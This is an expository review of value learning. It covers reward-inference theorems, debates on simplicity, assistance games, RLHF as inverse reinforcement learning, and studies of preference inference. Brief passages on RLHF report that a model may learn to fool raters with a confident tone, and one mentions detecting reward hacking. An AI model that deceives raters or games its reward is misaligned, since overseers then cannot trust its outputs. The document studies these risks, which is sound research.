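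These additions are equally short however complicated the guest is. If the longest is c bits, every degenerate account is within c bits of the simplest pair. By the same reasoning, a reward function's opposite, paired with the reversed planner, has nearly the same complexity as the original pair. Armstrong and Mindermann prove both results for any programming language in which c is small, and argue that c is small in ordinary languages. Someone would already have to know the sensible account to invent a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for it.

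Penalising slow programs as well doesn't change the conclusion. The indifferent planner never needs to run the guest's policy more than once, and neither does a greedy planner that can analyse the reward function's code. Without that ability, the greedy planner would have to run the policy once for every available action to find the one that earns 1. Requiring only the reward function to be simple would favour zero reward, and requiring a simple planner would favour the greedy one. An observer could exclude all three degenerate accounts by requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. Even then, the observer could divide the guest's situations into two groups and describe her as wanting nothing in one and as a rational pie-lover in the other.

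### The part that rests on argument

These proofs show that the degenerate accounts are simple, but they don't show that the sensible account is more complex. If it were the simplest, we could still find it using Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann think it is much more complex and give three arguments, but they label the claim a conjecture.

The argument starts with how much detail a sensible account must contain. Dan Ariely and colleagues found that the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, a bias that psychologists call anchoring. A sensible account has to specify how strong this effect is and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. In effect, it gives the size of the person's mistake in every situation. The degenerate accounts don't need this detail, because the pie-lover never makes a mistake and the pie-hater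 makes an equally bad one every time.

Second, they argue that much of this detail isn't in the person's behaviour, because people disagree about what counts as a mistake. In 1984 Joan Miller found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Ten years earlier, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about the Allais paradox, a set of gambles on which many people break a standard rule of rational choice. Participants disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds when the researchers argued for one side. An account that divides someone's behaviour into wants and mistakes therefore also reflects the culture, personality and recent conversations of whoever wrote it.

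Philosophers and economists have looked for a simple rule for inferring wants from behaviour, but have not agreed on one. Revealed preference, the most explicit candidate, is often a fair approximation, but it implies that anyone who fails to do something they could have done did not want to do it.

In the 2018 conference reviews of the paper, one reviewer thought that the regret theorem added little to Everitt's and that the result about simplicity was the important one. The reviewer also objected that the paper gave too little support for its assumption that information about biases is complex even once the policy is known. The authors' explanation then persuaded the reviewer, though it did not prove the assumption.

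### Whether the same argument would defeat physics

Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI safety researcher, replied that the argument proves too much, because it would apply equally to physics. Physicists explain the history of the universe, E, with laws L and initial conditions C, so that L(C) = E. This has the same form as p(R) = π and allows the same degenerate solutions. One theory begins with an empty void and has a single law, that E happens. Another takes E as the initial conditions and has laws that do nothing.

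Armstrong and Mindermann's reasons for thinking that the sensible account is complex also apply to physics. The true laws and initial conditions are complicated, they contain information that a list of events leaves out, and physicists have not finished finding them after centuries of work. By the same reasoning, physicists could not use Occam's razor to find the laws of physics. Kokotajlo expected most philosophers of science to be unimpressed by such an argument.

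He then identified the possibility that the proofs leave open: the sensible account may be the simplest way to generate the person's behaviour. He called this the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis. Each degenerate account contains the person's policy. If the shortest way to write that policy is to describe someone with certain wants and biases, then each degenerate account contains the sensible one plus some extra code, and is slightly longer.

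This makes a very large difference. Suppose the shortest program that generates the guest's behaviour is a million bits long, and adding 50 more bits turns it into the account on which she wants nothing.

| | If the sensible account needs 10,000 extra bits | If the sensible account is the simplest |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the sensible account | 1,010,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Length of the account on which she wants nothing | 1,000,050 | 1,000,050 |
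| Account that Occam's razor favours | She wants nothing, by 2⁹⁹⁵⁰ to 1 | The sensible one, by 2⁵⁰ to 1 |

Kokotajlo argued that none of the three arguments shows which column is right. A sensible account may be very complex, but so is human behaviour, since it comes from a vast, messy network of neurons, and only their relative complexity matters. The account does contain more information than the policy, but so does every way of generating the policy, including the shortest. For example, the phrase "a thousand nines" is much shorter than the number it describes, yet it contains the spelling of "thousand", which the number does not. Physicists and philosophers have not worked through all possible programs in order of length, so the failure of their long search is weak evidence about what doing so would find.

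### Armstrong's answers

Armstrong agreed that the result about degenerate accounts has much stronger formal support than the claim about sensible ones. He defended that claim by comparing two computer files, each compressed as far as possible. One unpacks into a person's behaviour, and the other into her behaviour and a map of her mistakes. The second must be larger unless some short instruction can produce the map from the behaviour. Nobody has found such an instruction, which he took as evidence that none exists. Kokotajlo replied that this argument assumed its conclusion. If his own hypothesis is true, the shortest program for the behaviour already contains her wants and biases, and a short instruction could extract the map from it.

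Armstrong also warned that dividing behaviour into wants and mistakes feels simpler than it is, because people do it instinctively. Specifying in code how they do it is very hard. Ruling out the three degenerate accounts by hand would not help much either. It would take only two bits of information, but other accounts nearly as bad would then rank first. Someone who excluded all of those would in effect have written the sensible account themselves.

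Armstrong's main objection to the comparison with physics is that physicists can safely ignore the difference between theories that make identical predictions. His *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* describes a theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No observation could change the relative probability of the two theories, but this doesn't matter because an engineer could use either one. Two accounts of a person, however, can make identical predictions and still imply that a helper should do opposite things. One commenter gave the example of a man who drinks coffee and has never tried heroin. He may not really want the coffee, and drink it through some weakness. Or he may really want heroin, since he would enjoy it and seek it out once he had tried it, in which case he is making a mistake by not trying it.

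Kokotajlo answered that physicists want more than predictions. Even if they knew every event in history, they would still need laws to work out what would have happened if, say, someone had posted nuclear launch codes on the internet. Two theories could both fit all of history but imply different answers to that question. A person's policy, however, already covers what she would do in situations that never arise. Armstrong pointed out that a physicist with unlimited data and computing power could work out the laws, while a helper with the same resources would still have to decide which parts of the policy were mistakes.

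A commenter in the same discussion similarly argued that Occam's razor is good enough for predicting behaviour, and fails only when an observer uses it to divide behaviour into a planner and a reward. In the commenter's view, many divisions are about as simple as the right one, so the right one would be the simplest only by luck, unless a reward function in people's heads really does drive what they do. The commenter would be astonished if it did. Kokotajlo objected that the wrong divisions might all be slightly altered copies of the right one, and therefore longer to describe.

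He is right that Armstrong and Mindermann have not proved their conjecture, but he said during the exchange that he didn't believe his own hypothesis. He expects better theories of the brain to describe it with many components rather than two, and people would then have to debate which components a machine should serve and which it should try to improve on. Anyone who planned to find human values by looking for the simplest account would need good evidence for the hypothesis, which nobody has produced so far.

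Even if the hypothesis is true, the sensible account's opposite is still a problem, because the two differ by little more than a pair of minus signs. In a language that describes people as avoiding costs instead of seeking rewards, the sensible account could be the one that needs the minus signs. Kokotajlo thought this argument also proved too much, since any theory has a twin with two changes that cancel out, and Occam's razor works anyway. But a physicist who picked such a twin would still make the right predictions, while a helper that picked the sensible account's opposite would work against everything the person wants.

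Simplicity can still help an observer who assumes that people usually try to get what they want. Kokotajlo's example is a man who says he cares about the poor but gives little, makes sure others see him give, and chooses ineffective charities. Many people would conclude that he wants others to think he cares. This is simpler than believing him and finding a separate excuse for each of these facts.

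### Kosoy's test for goals

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, disputes Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion directly. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), she argues that an observer can infer goals from behaviour by asking how much skill each goal would explain. Leaving aside the person's beliefs, the score she gives a goal is roughly

length of the shortest program that achieves the goal at least as well as the person − length of the shortest description of the goal.

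The goal with the highest score is the best candidate for what the person wants. Here is how this might work for a chess champion. The lengths are in bits and are invented, and only programs that run in a reasonable time count.

| Possible goal | Shortest program that does as well as she does | Description of the goal | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| To win at chess | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 999,000 |
| To make exactly the moves she makes | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0 |
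| To lose at chess | 10 (resign at once) | 1,000 | −990 |
| Nothing | 10 (do anything) | 10 | 0 |

Under this scoring, a goal scores well only if the person is good at achieving it. This rules out wanting nothing, wanting the opposite, and wanting to do whatever she does, which is the goal Armstrong and Mindermann gave the rational pie-lover. But a woman who very much wanted to lose, and was so confused that she always won, would score as someone who wants to win.

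Kosoy's proposal is compatible with the theorem that any reward function fits any policy, because it adds what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, an assumption about wants or mistakes that behaviour alone cannot supply. Armstrong and Mindermann believe that people share such assumptions, since people often agree about what others want. Kosoy assumes that people are fairly good at getting what they want. She defends this by noting that people often change what they do when they learn they have been irrational. She concludes that irrationality mostly reflects noise or a lack of information or computing power, rather than what people fundamentally want.

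Kosoy's written version of the measure ignores how long programs take to run. A short program could play chess perfectly by examining every possible continuation of the game, though it would take longer than the age of the universe to choose a move. Because that program is both short and perfect, it would reduce the champion's score to almost nothing. When a commenter raised a general form of this problem in the discussion of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy said she was aware of it and regarded this version as a toy model. A realistic version would have to account for computing time.

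In another version, Kosoy compares the person with random behaviour instead of short programs. A commenter noticed that if every sequence of actions is equally likely, and the person takes more actions than there are bits in a description of her brain, the inferred goal could be to act exactly as that brain would.

Kosoy also conjectured that an ideal agent's policy would determine its goal almost completely, at least when the observer knows the agent's initial beliefs. She has since accepted that the conjecture is false as stated. In one counterexample, a second goal matches the agent's true goal except that everything following an action the agent never takes is worth zero. The agent behaves the same way under both goals. She thinks a modified version of the conjecture may still be true.

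For value learning, the most important question is how the measure deals with imperfect people. Kosoy wants to use it for what she calls superimitation, in which a machine takes a person's policy and pursues the same goals much better than the person does. But she expects the measure to identify goals exactly only as the person approaches perfection, and nobody can improve on a perfect agent. With anyone less capable, the machine's errors about what the person wants might cancel out the benefit of its greater skill. Kosoy suggests giving the machine an advantage that doesn't depend on understanding the person better, such as much faster hardware.

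Martín Soto's *A short critique of Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA*, which discusses an earlier form of the plan, raises the related worry that human biases may be too numerous and systematic to separate from values. If nearly everyone eats more sugar than is good for them, a goal that includes sugar may be simpler than one that includes health and treats eating too much sugar as a mistake.

### Looking inside

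Kosoy intends to use more than people's visible behaviour. Under her plan, the machine would identify the computations taking place in the world and pick out those that belong to agents. She suspects that some of a person's inner mental life would then count as part of the policy. That would also help with desires that never affect behaviour, such as one that a person always suppresses, because watching alone could not reveal them.

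Armstrong and Mindermann use a poker game to show how information of this kind could help. A woman holds a hand that only one unlikely pair of cards can beat, but her opponent, Bob, is betting as though he has that pair. She calls his bet instead of folding. She may want money and expect to win because she has worked out the odds from the cards. Or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win a large sum, and expect to lose because she has judged from his confidence that he has the better hand. The two reward functions are exact opposites, and her call is rational under either one, given the beliefs that go with it.

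Even if she knew Bob's cards, watching her play wouldn't be enough to show what she wants. If she folded winning hands, most people would say that she wanted him to win. But Armstrong and Mindermann point out that this interpretation already relies on a great many normative assumptions, for instance that she isn't trying to win and failing.

An observer who could read the procedure she follows would have better evidence. In one version, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half. In the other, she estimates it from Bob's manner and calls if it is below a half. The observer would still have to know which part of the procedure represents her chance of winning. The brain has no labels like the names a programmer can give variables, so a neuroscientist would first have to work out what each pattern of activity stands for.

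## Learning from what people say and from working with them

A person can show a helper what she wants by telling it, correcting it, choosing between two things it offers, or switching it off. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) applies the Boltzmann rule to all of this evidence by treating each act as a choice from a set of options.

### A request as a choice

The observer first has to specify the option set, C, which is everything the person could have said or done instead. He also needs a grounding function, ψ, which translates each option into something the robot might do. A reward function gives numbers to what the robot does, so a sentence has no reward until someone translates it. The probability that a person with reward function R chooses option c is then

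P(c | R) = exp(β × R(ψ(c))) / Σ_c′ exp(β × R(ψ(c′))).

If an option could lead to several behaviours, R(ψ(c)) is their average reward. Here is how some common kinds of evidence fit.

| What the person does | What she could have done instead | Assumed meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Picks one of two routes | Pick the other | She prefers the route she picked |
| Demonstrates a route | Demonstrate any other route | She prefers this route to the rest |
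| Pushes the robot's arm aside | Push it any other way | She wants a smooth movement through the new position |
| Switches the robot off | Leave it running | Stopping there is better than carrying on |
| Scolds the robot | Praise it | She prefers what she had expected it to do |
| Says "avoid the rug" | Give any other instruction | She wants some route that avoids the rug |

The second row is ordinary IRL.

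Suppose a guest says "I want pie" when she could also have said "I'd like something sweet" or "Nothing for me". The robot would respond to the first remark by bringing pie, to the second by bringing pie or ice cream with equal probability, and to the third by doing nothing. In this example, β is 1, anything she wants is worth 2, everything else is worth 0, and three accounts of what she wants are equally likely beforehand.

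| What she wants | Chance of "I want pie" | Chance of "something sweet" | Chance of "nothing" | Probability after she asks for pie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pie and nothing else | 67% | 24% | 9% | 45% |
| Anything sweet | 47% | 47% | 6% | 32% |
| An end to an argument about politics | 33% | 33% | 33% | 23% |

The first account gains on the second because a guest who would be happy with anything sweet could easily have said so. If the observer leaves "something sweet" out of the option set, the two accounts tie at 39 per cent. (Assuming the wrong options can do more damage than this, as Freedman and colleagues found.)

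The grounding matters as much. In this table, the remark affects only what the robot brings, so a guest who wants to end an argument gains nothing by asking for pie. If the observer assumes that either request for food would also change the subject, that guest's chance of asking for pie rises to 47 per cent, and the three probabilities become 42, 29 and 29 per cent.

Listeners make this kind of comparison all the time. A robot that stands still has obeyed the instruction "Do not go into the water", but someone who wanted it to stand still would have said "Stand still". Linguists call this pragmatic reasoning, and Jeon and colleagues show that their formula for language is equivalent to a standard model of it.

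An observer can combine different kinds of evidence by multiplying their likelihoods, provided that they are independent given the reward function. If the guest asks for pie and then takes ice cream when the robot offers both, the probability that she wants only pie falls from 45 to 17 per cent. Each kind of evidence can have its own β, so an observer who thinks people are more careful when they ask for a dessert than when they take one can give the request more weight.

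In simulations, Jeon and colleagues found that a robot learned most from demonstrations at first, and from comparisons once it had a rough estimate of what the person wanted. They also point out that people choose which kind of feedback to give. Hitting the off switch instead of correcting the robot suggests that a small correction would not have been enough.

### What words add to acts

Speech lets an observer ask about situations that may never arise. Watching how the woman in the game reserve responds to lions, however many times, would not show whether she wants to live for her own sake or for her children's, but she could tell the observer. Similarly, no record of a commuter's waits under one timetable could show whether the commuter dislikes standing about or being let down, but asking might settle it.

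But her answer is still behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to it too. A woman who hated pie and always chose the worst available option would also say "I want pie". To learn anything from the guest's words, the observer needs the normative assumption that people generally say things that get them what they want. Hardly anyone would dispute that assumption.

### Why a person who knows she is being watched will teach

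In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) find two flaws in having a robot watch people, infer their reward function and act on it. The first is that the robot would adopt the reward function as its own. If it learned from watching a person in the morning that they want coffee, it would try to get coffee for itself instead of for them. The researchers instead give the robot the fixed objective of maximising the person's reward, whatever that turns out to be.

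The second flaw is harder to remove. IRL assumes the person behaves as she would if nobody were watching. But making a cup of coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone to make it. A good teacher would show the robot where the spare coffee is and explain what to do if someone leaves the pot on the hotplate. The robot would ask what the button with the steam symbol does.

Cooperative IRL, also called an assistance game, is a Markov decision process with two players, a human and a robot, who both receive the reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ). Here s is the state, a_H and a_R are the players' actions, and θ represents what the human wants, which only she knows. Because they share the reward, the human gains by teaching and the robot gains by learning, without anyone adding those goals separately.

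In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. The human values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1. She goes first and can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot watches, then chooses to make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so she likes staples very slightly more. On her own she would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. But a robot that saw two staples and assumed she was an ordinary expert would conclude that θ was below 0.5, probably well below, and make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each, she gives up 0.02, but the robot then makes 50 of each, worth 50 to her, which is 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

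Making one of each brings her 1 + 50 = 51 in total, while making two staples brings her 92(1 − θ). The mixed choice is therefore best when θ is between 41/92 (about 0.446) and, by symmetry, 51/92 (about 0.554). An expert working alone would choose it only when θ is exactly 0.5. Designers should therefore expect people who understand how a robot learns from them to behave differently from what IRL assumes.

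The experiment used a robot on a grid. In the first half of each game, a simulated human steered it. In the second half, it started from a random square and steered itself, using whatever it had inferred by maximum entropy IRL. The expert human went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned where that was and little else. The teaching human chose the path τ that maximised

φ(τ) · θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²,

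where φ(τ) is the path's feature counts, φ_θ is the counts that the best policy would produce on average, and η sets how much reward she will give up in order to teach. In the researchers' illustration, she visited both good areas. Over 500 random reward functions, the robot lost significantly less reward after lessons than after expert demonstrations, whether there were three features or ten.

The lessons worked best when the robot expected its teacher to be fairly reliable but not perfect. If it expected random behaviour, it learned nothing, and if it expected perfection, too many reward functions predicted the same path. The experiment shows that teaching helps the robot learn, but because no real person took part, it doesn't show that people teach this way.

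### When the robot expects a lesson

In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) model a robot that takes into account that the human is teaching it. The human still follows the Boltzmann rule, but the value of each action now depends on what the robot will conclude from it. The robot therefore interprets the action as a hint about what the human wants. Each side's rule depends on the other's, and the researchers find a pair of rules that are consistent with each other.

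In their simulated kitchen, a woman wants soup, but the robot thinks she wants salad. Only the salad contains spinach, and she waits instead of chopping any. A robot using plain IRL learns too little from this to revise its guess. A robot that expects hints reasons that she would have started on the spinach if she wanted salad, so it switches to soup. With four recipes, the two approaches succeeded this often:

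| Reliability of the human's choices | Plain IRL | Robot and human who allow for each other |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Always best | 71% | 100% |

Each simulated human behaved as her robot's model predicted, but a real cook may not. Suppose the robot initially gives soup and salad equal probability, and its model predicts that a teacher will pause 80 per cent of the time if she wants soup and 10 per cent if she wants salad. After one pause, the robot gives soup a probability of 89 per cent. But if she paused only to answer the phone, the pause was not evidence of which dish she wanted.

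Mistaking a teacher for an ordinary expert looks safer than the reverse. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' experiment, the robot made this mistake and still learned more from teachers than from actual ordinary experts, because the teachers had chosen their lessons for a robot that would make it. A robot that doesn't know whether someone is teaching it therefore has some reason to assume she isn't.

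Even willing partners can misunderstand each other if they assume different conventions. Fisac and colleagues imagine a woman who presses a blue or a red button to request a blue or a red object. It is natural to match the button to the object's colour, but mathematically the reverse would work equally well if both sides expected it.

### Assistance games with more than a few goals

Early assistance games had about ten possible goals or fewer, because a robot planning under uncertainty has to consider how its beliefs will change. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) cut the calculation by an exponential factor, using the fact that the human already knows everything relevant. Their method also works for humans who are not perfectly rational.

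Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) tackled a much larger problem in *AssistanceZero*. In their version of the video game Minecraft, a person builds a house from blocks and an assistant helps without seeing the plan, which is one of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possibilities. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO, learned to do almost nothing, because a block placed by guesswork is usually wrong and loses a point. AssistanceZero instead trains a neural network to predict the plan and the person's next actions, and uses those predictions to search ahead. With a simulated builder, it cut the builder's own actions from 200 to 158 and raised the share of the house finished from 71 to 80 per cent.

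The researchers also compared eight models of the builder with real players to find the best one. One model was roughly Boltzmann-rational. Working alone, it finished 79 per cent of a house in three minutes, while people finished 25 per cent, and it predicted their individual actions worse than any other model. Models that only imitated recorded players predicted actions well but built too slowly. The most useful model combined imitation with some planning and finished 26 per cent in three minutes. This is direct evidence against Boltzmann rationality, the usual behavioural model, in a task with thousands of possible actions. Only 18 recorded sessions with five players were needed to find a better model.

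Real players then built the same house with different helpers. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, they gave AssistanceZero 3.1 on average, a human expert 4.0, and an assistant trained to imitate that expert 1.7. They were impressed that when they broke one misplaced block, AssistanceZero often removed the others like it. However, the players were copying a plan from the experimenters. The assistant had also trained on houses with known plans, and nobody has such a plan for what a person wants in life.

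Assistance games also give a rule for when to ask. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) have a language model list what the user might mean, simulate her answers to a question, and ask it only if the expected improvement outweighs the effort of answering. Suppose a guest who says "something sweet" is equally likely to want pie or ice cream. The right dessert is worth 1, the wrong one is worth 0, and having to answer a question subtracts 0.1. Guessing has an expected value of 0.5 and asking has 0.9, so the helper should ask. But if the guest can swap the wrong dessert for the right one at a loss of 0.1, the expected value of guessing rises to 0.95, and the helper should guess.

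In a test on cooking tasks where users had hidden preferences, such as for non-dairy milk, their method satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of the preferences. A model fine-tuned to ask good questions satisfied 44 per cent and asked about five times as many questions. In a separate test on ambiguous questions, ordinary reasoning models asked for less clarification when they were set to think harder. Language models simulated the users in both tests, so it is still unknown how well the method would work with people.

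*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) reports that using a larger model to simulate users improved the resulting assistants only if the simulator had been trained on what real users wrote. Prompting a larger model to play a user brought no significant gain.

Some limits will remain even with better models of people. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies a human and an assistant who play repeatedly and learn as they go. It gives fast algorithms that in the long run earn at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the reward that the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. It also proves that no fast algorithm can guarantee a larger share, unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) avoids much of the planning in an easier case, where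 one step by the human is enough to resolve the robot's uncertainty. Its strategy is exact in that case, and a robot can compute it as it works.

### How comparisons train language models

Most people who have used an AI system have used one trained by reward inference. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters see two of a language model's answers to the same question and pick the better one. As the textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes, engineers use these choices to train a reward model, a second language model that scores each answer. They then train the first model, typically with PPO, to produce answers that score well.

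For a question x, a preferred answer y and a rejected answer y′, the reward model r minimises

−log σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The quantity inside the logarithm is the probability that a Boltzmann-rational rater with β = 1 would pick y. That probability is exp r(x, y) / (exp r(x, y) + exp r(x, y′)), and dividing the top and bottom by exp r(x, y) gives the form in the logarithm. If raters prefer one answer 73 times in 100, the gap in reward is about 1, as it was for pie and cake. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) therefore reviews this kind of training as a branch of IRL.

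Learning rewards from comparisons has the same ambiguities. Adding 5 to the reward of every answer to one question changes no comparison, because raters never compare answers to different questions. This ambiguity is harmless when a model is choosing between answers to that question. But the comparisons cannot show whether people care more about a good answer on chest pain than about a good limerick.

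The Boltzmann rule also treats raters' mistakes as random. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that a model can fool raters into approving an unhelpful answer, which gives it an incentive to deceive them. If a confident tone regularly wins over raters who can't check the facts, the reward model will treat the tone as something they want. Laidlaw and colleagues propose training language models in assistance games instead. A second model would play a user with a task, and a third, which could see the task, would judge whether the conversation had accomplished it. An assistant that fooled the user without completing the task would score badly unless it fooled the judge too.

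### Inferring what a language model has learned to pursue

Researchers also apply IRL to trained language models. Nobody can read a reward model's objectives directly from its neural network, so *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) suggests using IRL to reconstruct them from the language model's behaviour. The language model is then the demonstrator, so the result describes what training rewarded, which may differ from what the raters wanted.

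Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, tried this on models they had trained to avoid toxic language. They paired answers from before and after the training and assumed that the later answer was better. They modelled the reward as a weighted sum of the numbers a language model uses internally to represent an answer. Many sets of weights fit such pairs. To narrow them down, the method picks out the pairs that the current weights rank wrongly or score almost equally, and requires a wider margin between the rewards of the two answers in those pairs.

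They prove that this requirement always excludes some of the weights that fit. But it doesn't remove the ambiguity about direction. Multiplying all the weights by ten makes every margin ten times as wide, so any weights that put every pair in the right order can meet the requirement if they are large enough. The experimental evidence is better. The researchers knew the reward used in training, which nobody does for a person, and their method came closer to it than standard IRL did. Training a model afresh with the inferred reward reduced toxicity almost as much as training with the original reward had. *IR³* (2026) uses a related form of IRL to detect reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing what its designers intended.

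### How well language models infer what a user wants

*Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025) found that language models can generally use conversation to uncover preferences that a user has not stated, but that their success varied widely with the task. Language models also played the users and judged the results, so the hidden preferences were expressed by a model rather than a person.

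In the largest recent test, *JARVIS-Bench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), 42 participants logged their meals, work, shopping and leisure for 28 to 44 days and answered 100 multiple-choice questions about their preferences. The researchers then asked 54 language models to predict the answers.

| What the model could see | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 34.8% |
| The full log | 47.2% |
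| The log and a profile of the person | 50.7% |

The best model scored 55 per cent when given only the log. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score under any condition, 73.2 per cent, when it was also given a deliberately vague summary of the person's survey answers.

The log added about 12 points and the profile only 3.5, which Zhang and colleagues take as evidence that behaviour reveals more than description. But the profile came second, so it may have repeated what the log already showed. Language models had also written about half of the logged events, to fill gaps in the record and express preferences that the survey had revealed. When the researchers removed these events, the accuracy of four representative models with the log fell by 2 to 11 points, so real behaviour alone may have helped some models only a little.

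Participants had also marked moments when they would have liked help, and said why. Ten models, none of them among the newest, tried to identify those moments and give the reason. As with the guest and her pie, guessing that a person wants something is easier than knowing why. Even the best model gave a reason that matched the participant's in only about 40 per cent of the cases where someone wanted help.

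### When words and acts disagree

That test treated the survey answers as the truth, so it measured how well people's behaviour predicts what they say. Social media companies usually rely on behaviour. In April 2023 Twitter's ranking algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it for two minutes, and treated them as signs of what a user wanted to see. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared the algorithm's results with what users said.

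In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each user, and the researchers also obtained the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants saw all of these tweets in random order and reported which emotions each one expressed and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The table compares ratings of the algorithm's selection with ratings of the most recent tweets, in standard deviations, which measure how widely the ratings of the recent tweets varied.

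| Rating | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side afterwards | −0.17 |
| Wants to see tweets like it, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wants to see tweets like it, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Users said the algorithm served them barely better overall than the most recent tweets did, and worse on politics. But Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm, so an observer who inferred wants from time spent would conclude that it served them clearly better.

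The gap is modest, and the evidence for its two sides comes from different groups of people, because Milli and colleagues took the evidence on time spent from Twitter's experiments. Their own participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. However, they designed the study to rule out the explanation that people see angry tweets because they follow angry accounts. Both sets of political tweets reflected whom the participants followed, and the participants still liked the algorithm's selection less.

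The disagreement has two possible explanations. Angry tweets may work like the doughnut shop on the way to the café, drawing people into something they would rather avoid. Or people may want the tweets and prefer not to admit it, in which case their survey answers are misleading. The Boltzmann formula would resolve this through the β assigned to each source, but whoever chooses those values has to decide which source should count for more.

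Milli and colleagues also simulated a timeline of the ten tweets, out of roughly twenty, that each user most wanted to see. It contained less anger and hostility than the algorithm's selection. But nearly all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the user's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Users might have welcomed civil tweets from their opponents, but the survey covered only the roughly twenty tweets each user was shown. The algorithm had picked half of those for engagement, and few of the twenty may have been civil tweets from opponents.

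## Choosing which wants count

Steinhardt and Evans use a long-term smoker called Bob to illustrate how little behaviour can show about what a person values. They suppose that Bob would keep smoking in nearly every circumstance, even if there were a treatment that worked for everyone. He may be in denial about the damage to his health, or think he would start again whatever he did. An observer who concluded that Bob values smoking would predict his behaviour correctly in a huge range of situations, so watching him in more of them would not show that the conclusion was wrong.

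Steinhardt and Evans think it could well be a mistake to infer from Bob's smoking that he values it. They would expect a helper not to offer him cigarettes at random moments, and they deny that this is paternalism, because the helper would not be replacing Bob's values with someone else's. People use what they know about addiction to tell addicts from enthusiasts, but Steinhardt and Evans doubt that anyone can easily turn that knowledge into formal assumptions.

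A commenter on their essay took the opposite view, arguing that Bob does prefer to smoke and also believes that he prefers not to. People who dislike one of their wants often say that it isn't what they "really" want, but they still have it. In *Mistakes or Reflexive Preferences*, Ferreira proposes dividing such cases by whether the person identifies with the want behind an inconsistent choice. Bob's smoking would then be a mistake by his own standards if he wishes he could stop, but not if he would rather have cigarettes and a shorter life.

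The two sides can agree on everything Bob does and still disagree about which of his attitudes a helper should act on. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that settling this disagreement requires a normative assumption, and researchers have proposed several.

### Choices made after reflection

Someone who thinks for a week, consults experts and tries out each option seems more likely to choose what she values than someone who decides in a second. If so, a helper only has to predict what a person would choose on reflection. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) favour resource rationality, a theory that explains many apparent biases as sensible uses of limited time and attention. Habits, for example, save the effort of planning. If people choose badly because they lack time to think, their choices should be more trustworthy when they have more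 time. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that assuming resource rationality may avoid the problem with simplicity, since it favours accounts that make sense of people over accounts that are merely short.

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, doubt that people's choices can establish which of their choices to trust. Suppose Bob decides on Monday not to smoke on Friday, then smokes on Friday. An observer could ask him beforehand which decision should count. But he would be answering away from the cigarette, as he was on Monday, so his answer cannot show whether distance improves his judgement. Some people think it does, because it removes temptation. Others think that only someone with the cigarette in front of him appreciates what he would be giving up. Asking Bob how to choose between these views would raise the same question about his answer, and so on with no natural end.

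People can make conflicting choices even when they choose in advance. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes a field experiment in which workers chose a free snack for delivery a week later. Even for the same delivery time, they were more likely to pick something unhealthy, such as a Mars bar, if they chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, than if they chose after lunch. The time of day when someone chooses is a poor reason to want a different snack next week, but that doesn't show whether the healthy or the unhealthy choice was the mistake.

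A defender of reflection could reply that these workers had hardly reflected and might settle on one snack if someone told them about the pattern.

### People's own judgements of their mistakes

*When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022) reports a similar experiment with lotteries. Participants first reported which standard rules of rational choice they wanted their decisions to follow, with a financial incentive to answer truthfully. They then chose between lotteries. When a choice broke a rule they had endorsed, they could reconsider, and many revised their choices to fit the rule. This is good evidence that people regard some of their own choices as errors.

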